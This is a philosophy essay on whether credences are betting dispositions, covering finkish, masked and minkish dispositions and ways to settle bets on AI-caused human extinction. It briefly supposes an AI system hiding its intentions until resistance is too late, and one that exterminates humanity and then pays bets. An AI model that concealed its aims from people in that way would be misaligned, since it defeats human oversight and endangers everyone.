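Such beliefs seem easy to find. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines a diner at an eccentric restaurant who hasn't decided what to drink. The diner can still judge that red wine is more likely than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. Hájek also considers a credence that the diner had earlier in the day. On Spohn and Levi's view, it should vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, although the diner may have learned nothing relevant at either time. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives a case in which prediction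 and decision clearly differ. Neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they plan to make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will go because you believe them. Your prediction rests on evidence about what is likely, whereas a decision would rest on your reasons for going.

Rabinowicz thinks that a credence about which option one will choose may even be useful. If an option looks unattractive and one is very unlikely to choose it, there is little point in spending much time considering it.

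### Future acts and forgotten bets

A version of Spohn's argument works even if Anna isn't certain to run after betting that she will. Without a bet, she thinks she probably won't run, but once someone offers her a large enough gain for betting that she will, she thinks she will probably take the bet and then run. The offer changes the probability she assigns to running, so that probability can't be a disposition to respond to offers.

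Rabinowicz objects that this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to a run next month. A large enough bet made today would give Anna a reason to run then too. It would follow that she has no credence about any of her future acts that a bet could influence. Levi rejects that conclusion. He holds that people can predict their own later choices just as they predict other people's.

A defender can again suppose that Anna will forget the bet as soon as she makes it, which keeps future acts out of the argument and lets her price today match her credence. This doesn't help with a run she is deciding on now, because if she chooses the bet and the run at the same moment, she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz finds this reply convincing, but only on the assumption that credences are betting rates.

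Rabinowicz also devises a bet that could track a credence about a present act. Anna agrees to buy or sell, as the other party chooses, a ticket that pays 100 if she runs. She has no definite credence about which the other party will choose, not even that the two are equally likely, so the bet gives her no extra reason to run or to stay in. Suppose she judges the arrangement by the worst expected result that she can't rule out, and that her credence in running is 0.7. At a price of 60, she would expect to lose 10 if she had to sell. At a price of 80, she would expect to lose 10 if she had to buy. She expects no loss on either side only at 70, so that is the only price she will accept.

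People rarely know nothing about what the other party will want. If Anna thinks she is more likely to be the buyer, the arrangement gives her a motive to run. Rabinowicz accepts that the arrangement isn't a promising way to find out anyone's credences. The calculation also assumes that Anna has a credence in running, so it can't explain what that credence is.

### People whose work affects the risk from AI

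Denying credences about acts has consequences for many other propositions. If a person's credence in an event E depends on whether they perform an act H, the rules of probability give

> P(H) = [P(E) − P(E | not H)]/[P(E | H) − P(E | not H)].

Anyone with a credence in E, and a credence in E given each option, is committed to a credence in H. Spohn accepts that a deliberating person therefore has no credence in any event that depends on their choice. Hájek gives the example of a man who is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On Spohn's view, he can have no credence that she will worry until he decides.

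Carla, a hypothetical worker who tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour before release, is wondering whether to leave her job. She puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 0.100 if she stays and 0.102 if she leaves. An overall credence of 0.1005 would commit her to a 0.75 probability of staying. If she has no credence about whether she will stay, she has no exact credence in catastrophe either.

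This makes little difference to Carla. Her overall credence, if she has one, has to be between 0.100 and 0.102, which is far more precise than most people's opinions about AI. She also doesn't need it to decide, because she can compare the two conditional figures, which Spohn's argument doesn't affect.

The gap is much wider for someone with more influence. Diana runs an AI company and is deciding whether to release a new system. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.30 if she releases it and 0.05 if she holds it back. Based on her past decisions, she thinks the probability that she will release it is 0.4, so her overall credence in catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15. According to Spohn, she loses this credence when she starts to deliberate, and can then say only that the probability is between 0.05 and 0.30. Yet her staff, who have the same evidence about her habits, can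 all have a credence of 0.15. More plausibly, Diana still has that credence too, but has no use for it in making her decision.

### Missing and multiple fair rates

Rabinowicz and Eriksson show that when an offer to bet changes a person's belief in a proposition, there can be no fair bet on it for that person, or fair bets at many different rates.

Suppose that Anna's credence in an AI catastrophe by 2040 is 0.10, and that someone has solved the problems of paying the winner and making the prize worth having. An employee of an AI company offers to sell her a ticket that pays 100 if there is a catastrophe. She takes this as a sign that insiders aren't worried, and her credence falls to 0.07. If the employee had offered to buy a ticket from her instead, her credence would have risen to 0.14. She will therefore buy only at 7 or less and sell only at 14 or more, so she has no fair price, meaning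 one at which she would be willing to do either. She behaves like a cautious person whose credence is spread from 0.07 to 0.14, although before the offer her credence was exactly 0.10.

Bets on one's own acts produce the opposite result. Under Anna's original preference, running is worthwhile only if it earns her more than 4. Suppose she can buy or sell a ticket that pays 100 if she runs. At a price of 10, she can buy it, run and gain 90, or sell it, stay in and keep the 10. At a price of 90, she can buy it, run and gain 10, or sell it, stay in and keep the 90. She is willing to take either side at both prices, and at most prices in between, so 0.1 and 0.9 are equally good candidates for her betting rate. A defender of the hypothetical-bet analysis can't choose between them, because the analysis requires a price below which she would only buy and above which she would only sell.

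Diana's bets on catastrophe could have the same defect, even if payment were no problem. If she sold many tickets, the prospect of paying out might persuade her to hold the system back, and since she was undecided anyway, she would give up little by doing so. Buying tickets wouldn't affect her decision, because no prize would make her want a catastrophe. She would then sell at any rate above 0.05 and buy at any rate below 0.15, so between these rates she would take either side. Her credence of 0.15 is at the top of this range, but an observer could identify it only by already knowing that selling would influence her decision and buying would not.

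## Finkish and masked dispositions to bet

Ben's offer of a ticket made Anna suspect the coffee, and her credence that she would be asleep by midnight fell from 0.9 to 0.7. (This sets aside her worry that having money on the outcome would keep her awake.) A defender of the hypothetical-bet analysis can say that she was disposed to pay 90 all along, and that the offer removed this disposition before she could act on it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this reply attractive. Before the idea was applied to bets, philosophers had described wires and glasses that would lose a disposition in the same way.

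### Wires and glasses that fail the test

The simple conditional analysis equates a thing's disposition with what it would do if the stimulus occurred. C. B. Martin's counterexample circulated for years before he published it in 1994. He imagined a dead wire attached to a machine, the "electro-fink", which makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it, for as long as the contact lasts. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the wire is live according to the simple analysis, although it is actually dead until something touches it. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it, so that the wire is dead according to the simple analysis although it is actually live until then.

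Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, accepted this refutation. He called a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. One objection to Martin is that if the live wire takes any time to go dead, current should flow in that time, and if it takes none, the machine must act instantaneously, which no ordinary machine can do. Lewis replied that many responses take time. If the response is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone, the machine can be a fast circuit-breaker that lets the current start but cuts it off before it does any harm.

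Another objection is that the wire has only a compound disposition, part of which is a disposition to go dead. Lewis answered with a case in which the protection lies wholly outside the object. A sorcerer is fond of a glass. He does nothing to it, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it, so the glass wouldn't break if struck. Yet it is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concluded that it is fragile too.

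Ben's offer changes Anna's disposition to bet before she can act on it. She needs a few seconds to settle on a price, and in that time she begins to wonder about the coffee. If she had answered without thinking, she might have said 90.

Offers can also create credences, as Martin's original machine creates a current. Suppose someone tells Anna about a mountain road in Peru and offers her a ticket that pays 100 if the road closes this winter. She thinks about snow and landslides and settles on a price of 40. It was already true yesterday that she would settle on 40 if offered the ticket, but it would be odd to say that she had a credence of 0.4 yesterday about a road she had never heard of.

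### Masks, antidotes and mimics

A glass packed in thick padding wouldn't break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. Mark Johnston called such a disposition masked. The padding prevents the break without changing the glass, whereas the sorcerer's spell would change the glass itself.

Alexander Bird's antidotes can block a response after it has begun. As *Teleological Dispositions* points out, a poison may already be killing someone who then takes the antidote and survives. The poison was disposed to kill and the victim swallowed it, but it didn't kill. Bird's other example is a nuclear pile that is disposed to chain-react but doesn't when boron rods are lowered into it.

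In other cases, which philosophers call mimicking, a thing lacks a disposition but would respond as if it had it. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck. In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. So the dish would end up broken if someone struck it. Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* repeats the example of an iron cooking pot attached to a grenade with a sensitive detonator.

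All of these have counterparts in betting. The puritan who thinks gambling is a sin has a masked disposition. If his credence in a candidate's victory is 0.6, it stays at 0.6 when someone offers him a ticket, but he refuses to buy at any price. Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest that a defender could also say a bettor's disposition is masked when he faces the bookmaker who hides which side he will take. A bank that blocks Anna's payment after she has agreed to buy would be an antidote.

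The owner of a football team who bets on it out of loyalty is a mimic. Suppose his credence that it will win the league is 0.2, that backing the team is worth 50 to him, and that the shame of betting against it is as bad for him as losing 50. He will pay up to 20 + 50 = 70 for a ticket that pays 100 if the team wins, and he will sell one only for 70 or more. The hypothetical-bet analysis therefore puts his credence at 0.7. He will pay up to 80 − 50 = 30 for a ticket on the team's failure, so his prices add up to 100 and nobody can make a Dutch book against him. A larger stake may bring his betting rate closer to his credence. If his loyalty is worth 50 whatever the stake, he will pay only 250 for a ticket that pays 1,000, a rate of 0.25. But if the value of his loyalty grows in proportion to the stake, the rate stays at 0.7.

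Anna has lost her original credence by the time she names a price. The puritan and the team owner still have theirs, but something else determines what they do.

### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis thought that a better conditional could deal with finks. When someone strikes an ordinary fragile glass, the blow and some property of the glass, presumably its molecular structure, together cause it to break. He called this property the causal basis of the disposition. The sorcerer's glass has the same basis but would lose it if struck. Lewis therefore considered what would happen if someone struck the glass and it kept its basis anyway. This is more far-fetched than a blow alone, but we can still reason about it. It may be true both that the glass would lose its structure if struck and that it would break if it were struck and kept its structure.

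He required the basis to be intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the thing itself, not its surroundings. His example was Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition to hurt them is the brother's. Similarly, suppose Felix knows nothing about horses, and his sister telephones before every race to tell him what to pay. His prices depend on her opinions, and we shouldn't attribute those opinions to him before she calls.

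Lewis required that the blow and a property the glass keeps would together cause it to break. Requiring only that the glass keep some property as it breaks would be too weak, since a tough glass that a sorcerer would make fragile when struck might keep its colour. Lewis also required that the cause include every relevant intrinsic property of the glass. Otherwise a glass could count as fragile when it had only half of what it needs to be fragile and would acquire the other half when struck.

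He called the full formula "an unlovely mouthful". Applied to credence, it becomes roughly this:

> Anna's credence in A is x if and only if she now has an intrinsic property B that meets this condition: if someone offered her a bet on A and she kept B until she decided, the offer and B would together cause her to buy at any price below x and sell at any price above x, without requiring any other intrinsic property of hers.

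This gives the desired result for the coffee. If Anna stayed 0.9 confident while Ben made his offer, she would pay up to 90.

The formula also explains how a price can match a credence without expressing it. Lewis described a glass that, when struck, would lose one basis for fragility and instantly gain another. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had before. Suppose Ben's offer makes Anna suspect the coffee but also reminds her that he has fixed the noisy boiler, and the two effects cancel out. She pays 90, which matches her earlier credence of 0.9, but her price reflects the state of mind the offer produced.

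Lewis showed that a simpler formula, in which nothing intrinsic changes, holds too much fixed. A glass that didn't bend, compress or vibrate when struck wouldn't break. Likewise, if nothing in Anna's mind changed, she wouldn't hear the offer. A defender has to hold fixed only the part of her that matters, and so needs a way to identify that part.

### Whether the basis can be identified without mentioning the credence

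Lewis's formula seems to avoid the circularity of an "other things being equal" clause, which Martin had warned about. It requires only that some suitable property B exist, so nobody has to identify it. Just as fragile things can differ in their bases, people could have different bases for the same credence.

Anna has more than one property that fits the formula. Her 0.9 confidence that she will be asleep, together with her wish for money and whatever else she needs to act on it, would lead her to pay up to 90. But she also has opinions about Ben and the coffee, and a habit of drawing conclusions from what people do. Together with the same wish for money, these would lead her to pay up to 70. She has these opinions and this habit before the offer and would keep them after it. They and the offer would produce the suspicion that lowers her price, just as a glass's structure and a blow produce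 the vibrations that break it. The formula therefore gives her credences of both 0.9 and 0.7 in the same proposition.

Lewis noticed that his analysis allows a glass to be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, which he found surprising but unobjectionable. That may be fine for glasses, but a definition of credence is supposed to give one number. To get 0.9, a defender has to say that B is Anna's present confidence in the proposition, not the beliefs she would use to revise it. That is correct, but the definition was supposed to explain present confidence in a proposition.

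The same problem arises with the Peruvian road. Anna's general knowledge of mountains and winters is an intrinsic property that she had yesterday, and together with the offer it would cause her to settle on 40. So the formula implies that she had a credence about the road, even though it was designed to exclude dispositions that a thing acquires only when tested.

A defender might identify the basis empirically. Chemists can learn which molecular structures make glass brittle by breaking ordinary glasses, and then recognise the same structure in the sorcerer's glass without striking it. Neuroscientists might likewise study people who bet on dice and rain, where offers interfere very little, find the brain states that go with particular prices, and look for them in Anna. This isn't circular in principle, but it assumes that a credence of 0.9 about sleep resembles a credence of 0.9 about rain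 closely enough to be recognisable on a scan. To judge which bets were free of interference, the researchers would also need the ordinary understanding of belief that Rabinowicz and Eriksson think guides all such constructions.

For some propositions, it is also hard to say what would happen if the basis stayed in place. Anna's credence that nobody and nothing will offer her a bet today is 0.99. Lewis's formula requires her to keep this confidence while she considers an offer, so she would have to be nearly certain that the offer wasn't being made. There is no reason to expect someone in that state to pay 99.

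### Changing the description of the test

Lewis's formula doesn't handle masks, even for physical objects. The packed glass keeps its structure when someone drops it but doesn't break. Likewise, the puritan keeps his credence but refuses to bet, so the formula implies that he has no credence at all.

Lewis treated such cases as a problem of how to describe the particular stimulus or response. A poison is disposed to kill someone who swallows it without its antidote, so a person saved by the antidote is not a counterexample. He suggested that "fragile" may refer only to breaking by a direct and standard process, which would exclude styrofoam being torn apart by an angry listener. He added that not every dispositional word is restricted in this way. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

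Sungho Choi (2006), in *The Simple vs. Reformed Conditional Analysis of Dispositions*, argues that if we can exclude antidotes by describing the stimulus more carefully, as Lewis proposed, we can exclude sorcerers and electro-finks in the same way. The simple analysis would then handle every case, and Lewis's causal bases would be unnecessary. Busck Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, considers a range of strategies for protecting Lewis's analysis against masks and mimics, and similarly concludes that some fail and the rest threaten to make Lewis's amendments redundant.

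In *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, Cheng objects that Choi has only moved the circularity into the description of the stimulus. A complete description would have to list everything that could interfere with fragility, and Cheng doubts that this can be done without using the concept of fragility. Cheng makes a similar objection to Lars Gundersen, who held that the counterfactual needs to be true only in standard conditions. Cheng argues that the analysis is too vague to apply unless these conditions are specified, and that specifying them may presuppose the disposition.

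Cheng's objection is weaker for some bets than for others. The phrase "an offer that wouldn't change her credence" is plainly circular, but "an offer from a machine that she knows picks its questions at random" isn't. In the coffee case, such a machine would probably elicit a price near 90. It wouldn't remove the puritan's scruples or the team owner's loyalty, so the defender would have to exclude those too, and then superstition, boredom, a dislike of machines and so on. Anyone extending this list needs a way to recognise what belongs on it, and the items all seem to be things that make people's prices differ from their credences.

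Schlosser offers a more general proviso. Lewis required the object to keep its causal basis, whereas Schlosser supposes that the basis and the stimulus are independent, except that they interact to produce the response and this interaction may alter the basis. This excludes the sorcerer without mentioning him, and matches what people ordinarily assume when they call something fragile. Schlosser argues that a further modification deals with masks and mimics. The proviso makes good sense for glasses, but it leaves Anna's case ambiguous. If Ben's offer had no influence on her confidence, she would pay 90. But her opinions about Ben and the coffee are already independent of his offer, and they would lead her to pay 70.

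Other philosophers have given up conditionals of this form. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, maintains that no conditional account handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily, and uses networks of causal relations instead. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses equations that represent how variables depend on one another. Such a model could represent how Ben's offer affects Anna's belief separately from how her belief affects her price. That would describe the interference well, but the model couldn't define her belief by her price, because her belief would have to be one of the variables.

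### Whether a disposition can be finkish as a rule

Rabinowicz and Eriksson are unsure how to answer the claim that betting dispositions are finkish or masked. They accept a few finks and masks as exceptions, such as the wire with the circuit-breaker. But they find it strange for a disposition to meet interference in such a "pervasive and systematic way", and suggest that if interference were the rule, we might question whether the disposition existed.

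It seems wrong to doubt that a disposition exists merely because it is often finked or masked. Every wire in a building may have a circuit-breaker and still be live. Shops and removal firms pack most of their glasses, but the glasses are still fragile. Yli-Vakkuri describes a woman, Mary, who is disposed to smoke when she gets home from work, but whose flatmates always confiscate her cigarettes. She never gets to act on the disposition, but it is easy to believe that she has it. Schlosser also accepts that masking is fairly common among ordinary objects and people.

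In each of these cases we have some other reason to believe in the disposition. We can bypass the circuit-breaker or unpack a glass, and Mary's flatmates presumably know what she would do if they left her alone. Offers from a random machine could give us such a reason for many of Anna's credences, but not for her belief that nobody and nothing will offer her a bet today. We have no good reason to think she is secretly disposed to pay 99 for a ticket on it. Yet she surely has the credence, since she makes plans on the assumption that nobody will interrupt her. This suggests the credence isn't a disposition to bet, even a finkish one.

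Rabinowicz and Eriksson also argue that even if finkish betting dispositions are real and common, identifying credences with betting rates loses its main attraction, which was that bets can be observed. If offering Anna a bet usually removes or masks her disposition, then observing what she pays won't reveal it.

Anna's case also differs from the sorcerer's glass in that the sorcerer is outside the glass, whereas Anna's own reasoning lowers her price. Lewis thought that a disposition could have an internal fink, though he admitted that such cases were less likely to convince sceptics. *On Dispositional Masks* reports that Choi denies that dispositions such as fragility can have internal finks. If Choi is right and the same holds for people, Anna was disposed all along to become suspicious and pay 70 when Ben offered her the ticket, not to pay 90.

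### Live wires that are not disposed to conduct

Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, also rejects the standard description of external finks. He distinguishes the ordinary statement that a wire is live from the philosopher's paraphrase that it is disposed to conduct when touched by a conductor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these conventional and canonical dispositions. Most philosophers treat the two statements as equivalent, but Hájek thinks a fink can make the second false while the first stays true. A wire attached to Martin's machine in reverse is live, but it isn't disposed to conduct when touched, because the machine would prevent it. Likewise, the sorcerer's glass is fragile but isn't disposed to break when struck.

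Lewis would object that duplicates must have the same dispositions. Hájek replies that dispositions often depend on surroundings. A match in his kitchen is disposed to light, but an exact duplicate in a vacuum isn't. He also argues that Lewis is badly placed to object, because Lewis's own theory makes the truth of a counterfactual depend on how similar whole possible worlds are.

Hájek doesn't apply the distinction to credences, but it fits them well. "Anna is 0.9 confident" corresponds to "the wire is live", and "Anna is disposed to pay up to 90 when Ben offers her a ticket" corresponds to the paraphrase about touching. On Hájek's view, Anna would have the confidence but not the disposition, so the defender could no longer save the betting interpretation by crediting her with a hidden disposition to bet.

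The intuitions here are not decisive. Many philosophers would say that the protected wire is disposed to conduct when touched, and that this is what "live" means. But the hypothetical-bet analysis has a problem on either view. If these philosophers are right, her price reveals the wrong disposition, and if Hájek is right, she has no betting disposition of the required kind.

Finks are rather contrived, and Hájek thinks that more ordinary cases refute the simple analysis. A thing has a minkish disposition if it is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way but might not. Suppose a fragile glass has a 90% chance of breaking if struck. It is disposed to break, but Hájek denies that it *would* break, because it might survive. Some philosophers insist that there is a fact about which would happen, even if nobody can know it. Hájek answers that we can suppose someone does strike the glass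 and it survives by luck. It is then false that the glass would break if struck, but the glass was still fragile.

A disposition can also be minkish because the stimulus is described too broadly. A glass with one strong spot would survive a blow there but break if struck anywhere else. Saying only that the glass would *probably* break if struck doesn't help. The chance of breaking may be near 0 at the strong spot and near 1 elsewhere, in which case it isn't true that a blow would give the glass a high chance of breaking.

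Hájek argues that these cases refute Lewis's reformed analysis too. If a glass happens to survive a blow, no property of the glass joined with the blow to cause it to break. Since most fragile things might survive a blow, very few things would be fragile on Lewis's analysis.

Betting behaviour is minkish in both ways. Suppose Anna's credence in a candidate's victory is 0.3 and the stake is 100. At a price of 10, she will almost certainly buy. At 29, she can expect to gain only 1, and she might refuse because she is tired or can't be bothered. So it is false that she would buy at every price below 30, and the hypothetical-bet analysis, taken strictly, gives her no credence. A fairly easy repair is to look for the price at which she is as likely to buy as to sell. If her lapses are equally common on both sides, that price will be about 30.

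Differences between offers are harder to deal with. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to break when dropped if and only if it would break in most cases of being dropped. A similar rule for bets would set Anna's credence by the price she would accept in most cases of being offered a bet. Suppose she would pay up to 90 for the sleep ticket if a random machine offered it, but only up to 70 if someone who had been in the kitchen offered it. If most of the people likely to offer her such a ticket had been in the kitchen, the rule would put her credence at 0.7. Her credence would then depend on who was in the house, even if she didn't know that anyone was thinking of offering her a bet.

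### Having a credence without betting at it

So a person can have a definite credence but not bet according to it when offered a bet. We can't infer from the puritan's refusal that he has no opinion, or from the team owner's enthusiasm that he is optimistic. Someone who says their credence in an AI catastrophe is 0.1 and then declines a bet at that rate isn't necessarily insincere or mistaken about their own mind.

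Anyone who uses a fink or mask to explain why a person's betting doesn't match a credence still needs other evidence that the person has that credence. If the puritan refuses every bet, his refusals fit a credence of 0.2 as well as 0.6, so they don't show that he has a masked disposition to bet at 0.6. Better evidence might be that he cancelled a holiday because he expected to be working for the winner, or told his wife that he thought the candidate was slightly ahead.

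An ordinary extinction ticket looks like a case of masking, since Anna's credence of 0.1 survives the offer and she still refuses to pay. Lewis might instead say that a ticket nobody can cash is the wrong stimulus, like a poison taken with its antidote. Either way, the natural next step is to remove the obstacle and see what she would pay. This works for a packed glass, because removing the padding doesn't change the glass. But removing the mask introduces a fink if believing in a payer who outlives humanity lowers Anna's credence in extinction.

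## Outside bookmakers and other ways to suppose that extinction bets pay

Caplan and the others who bet real money on extinction solved the problem of payment by giving the pessimist the money first. Econlib (2012), an economics website, had recommended this design more than four years before Caplan's first bet. The design, which it called an "uninsurance policy", was for people who expected US government bonds to become worthless. For each $1 received, the pessimist would repay $2 with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. A lender who is sure that things will turn out fine would want the extra $2 only to cover the risk of default.

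Later bettors also worried about default. In the comments on Grilo's announcement, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one reader said they would consider betting up to $10,000 if the debt were secured against a building. Someone replied that, according to a person who had consulted a lawyer, no court would enforce such a contract. Another comment was that a pessimist would do better to give money to PauseAI now than to lock up twice as much as security. iter.ca's *Doom loans* also makes Sumner's comparison with an ordinary loan. It puts the interest at 7.18% a year if the borrower repays double after ten years, and notes that many lenders already offer loans repaid in a single payment at the end.

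Prepaid bets don't require Anna to believe anything strange, but they give only a bound on her credence, or a figure that depends on her discount rate. To get an exact figure, a defender of the hypothetical-bet analysis has to suppose that a winning ticket on extinction pays. Philosophers have proposed several suppositions that might help, mostly for bets in general. Applying these to extinction goes beyond what the philosophers wrote, and the figures for Anna are only illustrations.

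### Paying a human survivor

No living human can collect on a bet after humanity has died out, so a defender who wants Anna herself to be paid has to change either the proposition she bets on or Anna.

One substitute is the proposition that a single catastrophe will kill at least a billion people by 2040. Suppose Anna's credence in this is 0.25, made up of 0.10 for extinction and 0.15 for catastrophes with survivors. She can collect on a bet only if there are survivors, so the 0.10 adds nothing to the price she would pay for it. Even if it did, the defender would still need to know how likely she thinks such a catastrophe is to kill everyone, and nobody would be left to pay her if she bet on that and was right.

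Another substitute is a bet that pays on notice of extinction, for example when astronomers confirm that an asteroid is coming and nobody can stop it. Anna could then spend the money in the time left. But her price would reflect only her credence in extinction with notice. If that is 0.03, the bet doesn't measure the other 0.07 of her credence in extinction. This gap is serious for AI, because many people who fear extinction imagine a system that would hide its intentions until it was too late to resist.

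If the proposition stays the same, Anna has to collect her winnings as something other than a living human, such as a mind running on a computer. That is consistent with human extinction, but computers that can run human minds by 2040 would require far more advanced technology than she expects, and she may think extinction is more likely in a world with that technology.

Heaven, where Matthew Dumbrell planned to collect his winnings from William Hill, has an advantage over the computer, because the existence of an afterlife needn't give Anna any evidence about asteroids or AI. But believing in an afterlife might still change her mind about extinction. If she became convinced that God settles bets, she might also conclude that he would never let humanity die out, or that he had already chosen the date.

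### A bookmaker who outlives humanity

The defender can instead change who pays, by imagining an outside bookmaker that would survive human extinction and could settle bets on it. Suppose this bookmaker is an alien civilisation that watches the Earth and always pays its debts. If humanity dies out, the aliens will know that Anna's ticket has won, so the earlier argument for a price of 0 no longer applies. Who would receive the prize is a separate problem, so assume for now that Anna is satisfied on that point.

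Anna doesn't currently believe in any such civilisation. If one offered her a ticket, she would learn something about the universe, and her price would depend on her credence in extinction given the offer. Let p be her credence beforehand, and suppose that such an offer is L times as likely if humanity will be extinct by 2040 as it is if humanity will survive. By Bayes' theorem, her new credence is

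> pL/(pL + 1 − p).

If p is 0.10 and the offer is twice as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't, her credence rises to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. If the offer is half as likely, her credence falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. She would therefore pay up to about 18 in the first case and about 5 in the second for a ticket that pays 100, although her credence before the offer was 0.10 in both.

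It is hard to say which way the evidence points. The aliens might be interested only in planets in danger, which would put L above 1. But their existence would also show that a species can develop powerful technology without destroying itself, which would put L below 1. These effects might cancel out, but even a small imbalance matters, because Anna's credence stays between 0.09 and 0.11 only if L is between about 0.89 and 1.11.

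A defender could suppose that the aliens choose planets by lot, so that an offer doesn't single out the Earth as a planet in danger. But Anna would still learn that another civilisation had survived. Alternatively, everyone might always have known about the aliens, so their offer would be no surprise. Anna would then have grown up knowing that another species had survived the dangers she fears for her own. The offer might not change her credence, but there is no reason to expect that her credence would have been 0.10 before the offer. Stipulating that L is 1 would work, but this is a condition on Anna's credences, which the analysis was supposed to define.

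The aliens might also affect the outcome. They have a reason to prevent extinction if they have sold Anna a ticket, because they would lose money if humanity died out, and a reason to allow or even cause it if they have bought one from her. Leaving aside what the offer itself reveals, suppose Anna thinks extinction has a probability of 0.05 if the aliens sell her a ticket and 0.15 if they buy one. She will then buy only at 5 or less and sell only at 15 or more, so she has no fair price.

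Keeping the stake small would remove the financial motive, but aliens who can watch the Earth and pay its inhabitants may also be able to rescue them, and might do so out of kindness. Putting the aliens far away is safer. If they live fifty light years from the Earth and nothing travels faster than light, they won't see what happened in 2040 until 2090, too late to change it. Their existence would still provide evidence, though, however far away they are.

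If Anna's main fear is AI, the surviving payer could be the AI system that killed everyone. She wouldn't have to believe in aliens, and the payer would exist in exactly the cases where she needs one. But she would have to believe that a system willing to exterminate humanity would honour a debt to one of its victims. A system that careful to keep its promises to people seems less likely to kill them, so the more confident Anna is that it would pay her, the less reason she has to expect the extinction she is betting on.

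All these difficulties arise because Anna has to be convinced that the bookmaker making the offer exists. People don't demand this in conversation. If a friend asks Anna what odds she would accept if she could somehow collect, she may answer "nine to one" without believing in aliens. She ignores what the existence of a payer would imply and works out the odds from the credence she already has, so that credence can't consist in those odds. Her answer is informative, but it doesn't accurately predict what she would do if aliens actually offered her the bet.

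### A prize for something that outlasts humanity

Even the most reliable bookmaker needs someone to pay. If Anna cares about something that would still exist after human extinction, the prize could go to that. Grilo had such a cause when he arranged his bet with Colbourn. As he explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, most of his donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think that money does more good for animals and wanted to donate more to them. Under that bet, however, he wins only if there are people left to pay him. A pessimist who cared about animals would instead want a bet that pays out to help animals if humans go extinct.

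Suppose that Anna cares about a herd of elephants that depends on a solar-powered pump, and that she bets in days of pumped water. She gives up 10 days of the herd's water for a ticket that returns 100 days if humanity dies out. The herd therefore gains 90 days if humanity dies out and loses 10 if it survives. To settle the bet, a machine can have a button that someone must press each month, and register humanity as extinct after enough missed months.

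This arrangement needs no alien, oracle or afterlife. An engineer could build the machine now, and Anna could learn about it without changing her mind about extinction. The machine can't affect whether humanity survives, and it can pay out when no humans exist. In these respects, this is the least intrusive of the proposals.

It doesn't make the prize equally valuable in both cases. If people disappeared, the elephants could walk to rivers that farms now block, and each extra day of pumped water might do half as much good as it would if people survived. Anna's price would then be about 5, by the formula for state-dependent value. But if people would have brought the herd water in a drought, each extra day might be worth three times as much after extinction, and her price would be 25. How much good the water would do is at least partly a question about elephants, so it is easier to investigate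 than the value of money to someone who no longer exists. The defender still has to investigate it separately, because it can't be inferred from the price alone.

There is also the possibility that the elephants die too. Suppose Anna's credence of 0.10 consists of 0.04 for kinds of extinction that would spare the herd and 0.06 for kinds that would kill it. If the herd dies, nothing she wins or loses matters to her. Assuming that water is worth the same whenever the herd survives, her fair price c for a ticket that pays 1 satisfies

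> 0.04(1 − c) = 0.90c, so that c = 0.04/0.94, or about 0.04.

The price doesn't reflect the kinds of extinction that would also kill the elephants, and a disaster caused by AI might well be one of these. Choosing something hardier, such as bacteria deep in the Earth's crust, would solve this problem, but few people would give up anything to benefit bacteria. The recipient of the prize has to be something that Anna wants to help and that would survive whatever she fears. Nothing meets both conditions for someone who cares only about human beings.

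### A duplicate who bets from another world

Another approach is to let someone else do the betting. Rabinowicz and Eriksson report Sebastian Enqvist's suggestion that a person's credences at a given time are the rates at which a hypothetical alter ego would bet at that time. The alter ego lives in a different possible world and has been exactly like the person up to and including the moment of the bet, but she bets on what happens in the actual world, not in her own. In effect, she makes the bets we would make if we could "take a time-out from reality".

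Enqvist's proposal was meant to deal with bets that influence their own outcomes. If Anna's duplicate in another world bets on whether Anna will sleep, the bet can't keep Anna awake. Like the ideal adviser, the proposal separates the person who judges from the person in the situation. Although Enqvist did not have extinction in mind, the proposal also seems well suited to it, because the duplicate could still be alive to collect after everyone in Anna's world had died.

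Rabinowicz and Eriksson object first that the proposal removes only causal interference. An opportunity to bet can still be evidence about the proposition, and moving the bettor to another world doesn't change that. They also repeat the charge of circularity, because we can work out which imaginary bettor to construct only if we already know, independently, what Anna believes. Some decision theorists say that their subject is theoretically constructed agents, not actual people. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that nobody can observe such agents placing bets.

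The duplicate's beliefs also pose a problem for the proposal. She is exactly like Anna at the moment of the bet, so, like Anna, she doesn't think that she lives in a merely possible world while another woman lives in the actual one. When either woman wonders whether "we" will die out, she means the people around her. If someone offers the duplicate an extinction ticket, she will take it to concern her own world and, like Anna, refuse to pay for it.

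To bet on Anna's world, the duplicate has to know that it exists and that someone can observe both worlds and carry news between them. Anna has no such beliefs, so a duplicate who has them isn't exactly like her. Enqvist could let the duplicate learn these facts a moment later, but she would then get astonishing evidence before naming a price. She might wonder whether she is living in a simulation, or whether whoever connects the worlds could rescue one of them. The same worries arise with the alien bookmaker.

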